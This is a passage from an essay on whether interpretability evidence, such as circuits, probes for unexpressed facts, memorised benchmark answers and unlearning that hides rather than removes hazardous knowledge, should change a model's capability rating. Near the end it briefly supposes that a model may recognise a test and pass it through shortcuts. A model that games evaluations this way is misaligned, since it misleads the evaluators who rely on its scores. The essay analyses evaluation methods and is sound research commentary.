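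Nobody knows how much of it is like that. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can readily observe a neural network's internal states and intervene on them, which they can't do with a brain. Anthropic's researchers could test their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by changing the model's activity, but no one can run the same experiment on a person. So even if we had a perfect description of the model, we would have no equivalent description of a human to compare it with.

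Researchers could instead look for the premise statistically. They would group models by the level people already give them based on behaviour, and count how often each mechanism appears at each level. A mechanism that was common among expert-level models and rare among weaker ones would be evidence of expert level. This would require a large sample of closely studied models. Because the levels would come from behaviour, the method could help to place a new model but couldn't show that the behavioural levels were wrong.

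### A worked example

We can still ask how much a given finding ought to change our minds. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be at a higher or a lower level. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the model is at the higher level, divided by its probability if the model is at the lower one. To update the odds, we multiply:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

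The probabilities in this table are invented to illustrate the method, and each row starts again from even odds.

| Finding | Probability at the higher level | Probability at the lower level | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the higher level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a planning circuit | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| It passes a held-out test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Its high scores came from memorised answers | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |

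The planning circuit is very weak evidence about the model's level, because a model at either level would probably have one. Ten independent findings of the same strength would raise the chance to 79%, about as much as one held-out test would. But findings about one model are seldom independent, since a model that plans its rhymes probably plans other things in a similar way.

The result also depends on the initial probability. A sceptic who gave the higher level a 10% chance would move to 31% after the held-out test, or to 11% after the planning circuit.

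### When the numbers are reasonable

A ratio close to 1 is believable for planning. Researchers have found planning even in the lightweight Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it can't do much to distinguish stronger models. The exact figures of 0.8 and 0.7 are guesses, since researchers have looked for such circuits in very few models.

Internal evidence could be strong. If 80% of higher-level models had some mechanism and only 10% of lower-level ones did, finding it in a model would raise the chance that the model is higher-level to 89%, more than the held-out test does. But nobody has identified such a mechanism.

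Barez and colleagues stress that showing an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it. If an experiment shows only that some activity affects the last word of a line, we should expect that result whether the model is at the higher or the lower level, so the ratio is even closer to 1.

The held-out test has a large ratio partly because the scale defines levels by performance, so passing a broad and fair sample of tasks is almost the same as being at the level. A narrow test should get a smaller ratio, no matter how hard its questions are.

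Failing to find a mechanism is usually weaker evidence than finding one. If a perfect search found no planning circuit, the chance that the model is at the higher level would fall to 40%. If the method detects only a quarter of the circuits that exist, whatever the model's level, the probability of finding nothing is 0.8 at the higher level and 0.825 at the lower one, and the chance falls only to 49%. Present methods miss a lot, so an unsuccessful search should rarely change the estimate much.

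### Whether debunking evidence is stronger

In the table, finding memorised answers changes the odds most. One reason to expect this in general is that a single discovery can undermine many results. If a model had memorised a whole benchmark, its correct answers there would no longer be evidence of ability, whereas finding a planning circuit supports a claim about one kind of task.

But the figure of 9% depends on the assumption that reliance on memory is ten times more likely in a weaker model, perhaps because a stronger one could have solved the problems anyway. Contamination often has nothing to do with ability. If a developer collected the answers by accident, a strong model and a weak one would have been equally likely to see them, and both might repeat them. Learning this would give us reason to ignore the high score but not to think the model weak, so the probability would return to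 50%, where it was before the test.

To justify a lower figure, researchers would have to show that the model couldn't solve the problems without its memory of them. They could test this well by giving it new problems of the same kind, or by removing the memorised material and repeating the old test, provided the removal left its other abilities intact.

A sceptic who would lower a model's placement if a thorough investigation found memorised answers has to raise it somewhat if the investigation finds none. Using the probabilities in the table, the chance of finding none is 0.95 if the model is at the higher level and 0.5 if it is at the lower level, so this result raises the chance of the higher level to 66%.

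### Facts that a model holds and doesn't express

Internal evidence can also show that a test underrated a model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked in *Inside-Out* whether language models hold more facts than they express. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by listing possible answers to a question, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one, and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher.

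An external ranking of the answers uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, either when it answers the question or when someone asks it whether a proposed answer is true. An internal ranking uses a probe that the researchers trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than every external method the researchers try, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

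One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model, Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and ranking the answers by probability put the correct one higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight. The model did not write "Volvo Buses" in any of 1,000 attempts.

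Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 tries.

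The probe is linear and never saw the test questions during training, so it is very unlikely to have learned the facts itself. But picking a correct answer from a list is easier than producing one. When the researchers let the probe choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list where it was missing brought accuracy to 32.0%, but a user would have to know the answer already to do that. All three models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

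A later study by an overlapping team, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), found something similar in much stronger models without looking inside them. The team tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage where it originally appeared. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four different questions about it, including reversed ones. For instance, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first show but not which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

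GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall this way. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and recalled 63.3% of those. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and recalled 84.6% of those.

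Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right question may bring out knowledge that seems visible only in a model's internals. Their results on reversed questions support this. When models could choose from several answers, they did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, so they had evidently stored the link and failed without the choices because they had trouble retrieving it. Earlier researchers had taken such failures as a sign that models store facts in one direction only.

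Crediting a model with facts it stores but fails to produce has little effect on its placement. GPT-5 already had 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge in *A Definition of AGI*, so counting every fact it has stored would add one point. That scale also scores retrieval separately, and a model that can't retrieve what it has stored deserves a low mark there. On DeepMind's scale, which rates a system at its best, a fact should count if a better prompt or more time to reason brings it out. If only a trained probe can find the fact, the credit belongs to a system that includes the probe.

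### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or hazardous information, without retraining it from scratch. Afterwards, the model usually fails questions on the subject, as intended. The failure could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested on open-weight models appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 saved versions of models after eight unlearning methods and similarly found that information could seem forgotten while remaining accessible inside the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method reliably makes a model equivalent to one that never trained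 on the material.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It uses a behavioural test to distinguish concealed knowledge from erased knowledge, and classifies two unlearning methods as erasing it. After those methods were applied, an internal readout of the knowledge fell to the level of things the model had never known. The paper doesn't claim that no method could recover the knowledge, so part of the disagreement is about how thorough a removal has to be to count as forgetting.

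These findings matter a great deal to anyone relying on unlearning for safety. They also mean that a model's low score in the unlearned subject may understate its ability. Correcting for this can't put the model above its level before unlearning, and it applies only to that subject. The correction is also less certain than a good test result. *Measure, Don't Optimize* found that its internal measure could predict which models would recover the knowledge, but warned against using such measures as proof of deletion without independent confirmation.

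Both lines of research set a lower bound on what a model knows. If researchers recover knowledge with a probe or a readout, and have ruled out that the tool supplied it, the model has at least that knowledge. A failure is inconclusive, because the knowledge may be absent or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

### Separating recall from reasoning

If researchers could separate a model's memory from its reasoning, they could check how many of its results depend on each. But *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) calls it an open question whether the two use separate mechanisms.

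In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from reasoning in a model's weights. They measured how sharply the model's penalty for wrong predictions responds to small changes in different components of the weights, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Changing a component that many texts rely on has a large average effect, while changing one that matters only for a few memorised passages has a small average effect because most texts never use it.

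The researchers took OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, and removed the components with small average effects. The model then recited much less of its training text and got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. But it could still answer factual questions when given the relevant text, and its logical reasoning held up and sometimes improved.

This is good evidence that such a model does more than recite, since it could still reason after losing much of its memory. It also fits what Nikankin and colleagues found in other models, where arithmetic depended on many narrow rules. These findings don't show that the model had memorised individual sums. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic uses specialised parts of the weights whether or not a particular sum was in the training data, and they note that logical reasoning may need less precision than calculation. Imprecise edits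 to the weights might harm any task where a small error makes the answer wrong.

According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's activations governs the balance between reasoning and memory. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that one direction can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for recall. That alone shows that the model represents the two kinds of question differently, not that it answers either kind well.

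The results so far concern a few abilities in a fairly small model. To raise or lower a model's placement based on them, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a current model and across most of the tasks the scale covers. If a model lost its memorised material but kept its scores in mathematics, law and planning, it would be very hard to maintain that it only retrieves answers.

### What would change a placement

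The table shows what defenders of each main position should conclude from seven possible findings. These are inferences from each position's definition of intelligence, and its defenders might dispute some of them. People who reject a single scale have no overall level to change, so their column covers separate abilities.

| Finding | Performance compared with people | Models are already general | Learning efficiency | Mechanism matters | No single scale |
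|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural** | | | | | |
| Does well on many varied, private tests | Raise | Leave | Leave, unless it needed little practice | Raise slightly, as memorisation is less likely | Raise the tested abilities |
| Fails at tasks that most people find easy | Lower, if there are many | Lower, if there are many | Lower, if practice doesn't help | Leave | Lower those abilities |
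| Learns a profession with as little practice as a person | Raise | Leave | Raise | Leave | Raise those abilities |
| **Internal** | | | | | |
| High scores came from memorised answers | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower the tested abilities |
| A general method handles one task | Leave | Leave | Leave | Raise for that task | Leave |
| Many rough rules handle one task | Leave | Leave | Leave | Lower for that task | Leave |
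| The model holds facts it doesn't express | Leave, unless a prompt or harness brings them out | Leave | Leave | Raise for those facts, if they affect its behaviour | Leave, unless it can use them |

The "lower" entries for memorised answers assume that the placement was based only on those scores. If it was also based on other evidence, the level might not change. In the column for models that are already general, "leave" means that the finding adds support to a placement its defenders have already made.

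Only people who think mechanism matters would change a model's grade because of a circuit for a single task, and only for that task. The discovery that a model had memorised the answers is the one internal finding that would lead everyone to change its grade, because every position depends on the scores being evidence of something beyond the test.

### Whether internals should count at all

Someone who grades by performance could object to the lower half of the table because a level describes what a system can do. If an internal fact affects what the system can do, a good enough test will show the effect. Otherwise, the fact is irrelevant to the level. For example, memorised answers show up as lower scores on new questions, and Calderon and colleagues found stored facts by asking questions. Similarly, we wouldn't demote a surgeon because a brain scan showed that she operates largely by habit,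 as long as her patients did well, including the unusual ones.

This is right about what a level means on a performance scale, but it assumes that testers already have a good enough test. Real tests contain a limited number of questions, and a model that relies on shortcuts, or that recognises a test, may pass them all. Testers can use internal evidence to choose new questions before anyone depends on the model's answers.

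The objector can accept all of that and still say that internals only help us predict behaviour, and that behaviour alone determines the level. A probe that finds memorised answers would then be a reason to run another test, and the model's level would depend on the result. In practice, this is close to what many interpretability researchers want. But the objector still disagrees with Block, who denied that behaviour alone determines whether a system is intelligent. No experiment on a model would resolve that disagreement, because both sides could accept the same results and still use the word "intelligent" differently.
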